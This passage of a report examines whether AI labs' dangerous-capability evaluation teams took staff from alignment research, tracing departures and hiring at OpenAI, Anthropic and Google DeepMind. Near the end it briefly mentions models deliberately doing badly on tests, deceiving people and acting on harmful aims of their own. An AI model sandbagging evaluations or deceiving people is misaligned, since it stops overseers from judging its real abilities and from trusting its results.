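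The change favors applicants from other industries, because few safety researchers have repaired software flaws or worked with robots. But the adverts do not show who was hired, and an alignment researcher with good programming skills could have applied for many of the jobs.

Training programs are another possible source of evaluators. MATS, for example, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Measuring its contribution would require knowing how many graduates went into dangerous capability evaluation and what they did before the program. A count of all its graduates at Anthropic or Google would be too broad, because MATS also prepares people for interpretability and alignment jobs. Many newcomers come from physics, mathematics or software, and classifying them as safety researchers after a few months' training would hide those backgrounds.

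### Where evaluators and safety researchers went next

Moves out of evaluation teams are easier to document. All three heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team left the post for other work at the company, and Madry and Candela each held it for less than a year, according to the dates given by Reuters and Obsolete.

Madry went from evaluating dangerous abilities to research on AI reasoning, or how models work through difficult problems. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work, and Fortune (2025) described safety as a related part of his new role. But better reasoning makes a model more capable, so his move is the clearest case of someone shifting from evaluation toward capabilities. A former senior employee told Obsolete that the move was especially alarming because Madry had been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

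Candela left in early 2025 to become an intern on a team applying AI to health care, saying he wanted to write code again after many years as a manager. He helped write HealthBench, which tests how well and how safely models answer health questions but does not test for dangerous capabilities. He became head of recruiting in June and returned to technical work in February 2026. His case suggests that some people leave evaluation for personal reasons that have little to do with company policy.

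When he left, more than a year before the disputed reorganization of July 2026, OpenAI told Obsolete that it had already distributed preparedness work across several teams focused on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. With the work spread out this way, someone could have started or stopped doing evaluations without joining or leaving a team called Preparedness. The 2026 merger of safety and research under one executive makes such changes even harder to follow from outside.

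#### The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024

The best-known loss of safety staff at OpenAI happened while Preparedness was getting established. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024.

The 14 or so people left OpenAI rather than moving to its evaluation teams, so their departures don't show that evaluation work drew staff away from alignment research. The cofounder John Schulman, who led alignment work, went to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines Lab. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products. He also said the company was increasingly marginalizing people who focused on AGI safety and preparedness, so he did not think evaluators had benefited.

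After OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, some of the team's researchers moved to other teams at the company, where they could continue similar alignment research under different managers. One of them may have become an evaluator, but Kokotajlo mentions no such case in his account.

One of the people who left may have been an evaluator. Goldman's list of departures includes a Todor Markov, and Madry had named someone called Todor as one of his first two hires for Preparedness. If they are the same person, the fall that Kokotajlo counted included an evaluator as well as alignment researchers.

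Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April 2024, so he was estimating the later figure from outside. His numbers also leave out anyone the company hired to replace those who left. They are good evidence that OpenAI lost experienced safety researchers, but they don't show where its evaluators came from.

### Did evaluation take people from alignment research?

Evaluation teams can reduce alignment research only if their staff would otherwise have done that research. When someone transfers from alignment to evaluation, how much research is lost depends on who replaces them.

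Suppose four alignment researchers at a company become evaluators, and the company refills three of their posts, two with people new to alignment and one with an alignment researcher from a rival. The company then has one fewer alignment researcher, and the world has two fewer, because the rival has also lost one. If the company had left all four posts empty, it and the world would each have four fewer. Counting only the transfers would give four in both cases.

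The evidence from Anthropic is mostly against a large transfer of staff from its alignment team. Graham, Lucas and the physicist did not come from that team, and the job adverts were for engineers and subject specialists. Hiring them increased total safety work unless they would otherwise have become alignment researchers, which seems unlikely for an Air Force officer or a government adviser. But these are only three of the 15 people, and some of the other 12 may have transferred from alignment.

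Anthropic has, however, used alignment researchers' time for evaluation without changing their jobs. One of its alignment teams reviews every capability report and safeguards report for mistakes, according to a member's talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The member described the evaluators as the "first line of defense" and this team as the second. The team also does its own research. If a team of six spent a third of its time on reviews, its research would lose the equivalent of two full-time researchers, but they would not appear in a count of staff transfers.

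That loss may be partly offset. Researchers who study how models deceive people are well placed to notice when a model has deliberately done badly on a test, and problems they find in real evaluations can suggest new research. The loss is greatest when reviews become routine and a less specialized employee could do them.

The strongest case that evaluation drew some researchers away from alignment is Google DeepMind, where evaluators and alignment researchers belonged to the same group and could move between projects. But the group grew so fast in 2023 and 2024 that it could have staffed evaluation mainly with new people and kept about as many alignment researchers as before. If it did, evaluation could have reduced alignment work only by filling new jobs that might otherwise have gone to alignment researchers.

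A graduate who chooses an evaluation job over an alignment job never transfers between the two fields, but alignment can still lose a researcher. If evaluation jobs are more plentiful and better paid, this effect could be larger than that of transfers. It would not appear in the employment history of anyone who went straight into evaluation.

The departures of 2024 reduced OpenAI's alignment research, but they were not transfers to evaluation. Evaluation lost its leader when Madry moved to research on reasoning. OpenAI later hired Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of Preparedness. He had been on Anthropic's technical staff and was not known for alignment research, so it is uncertain whether alignment lost anyone.

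Whether a transfer does harm also depends on how valuable each kind of work is. According to an argument posted with *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruiting notice for the company's safeguards staff, preventing misuse of Anthropic's service reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than work on misalignment does. The stated reasons are that misuse is a smaller danger, that it is closer to being solved, and that someone blocked by Anthropic could turn to stolen models or to open-weight models about 6 to 12 months behind the best. On this view, moving an alignment researcher to misuse work would be a poor trade even if it made Anthropic's products safer.

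The argument is about safeguards and applies less well to evaluation. Evaluators who find a new biological or cyber danger can warn governments and other developers, including those that release open-weight models. Tests of autonomy and self-reasoning are also directly relevant to misalignment, since they measure whether a model could act on harmful aims of its own. An alignment researcher who moves to those tests may still be working on much the same problem.
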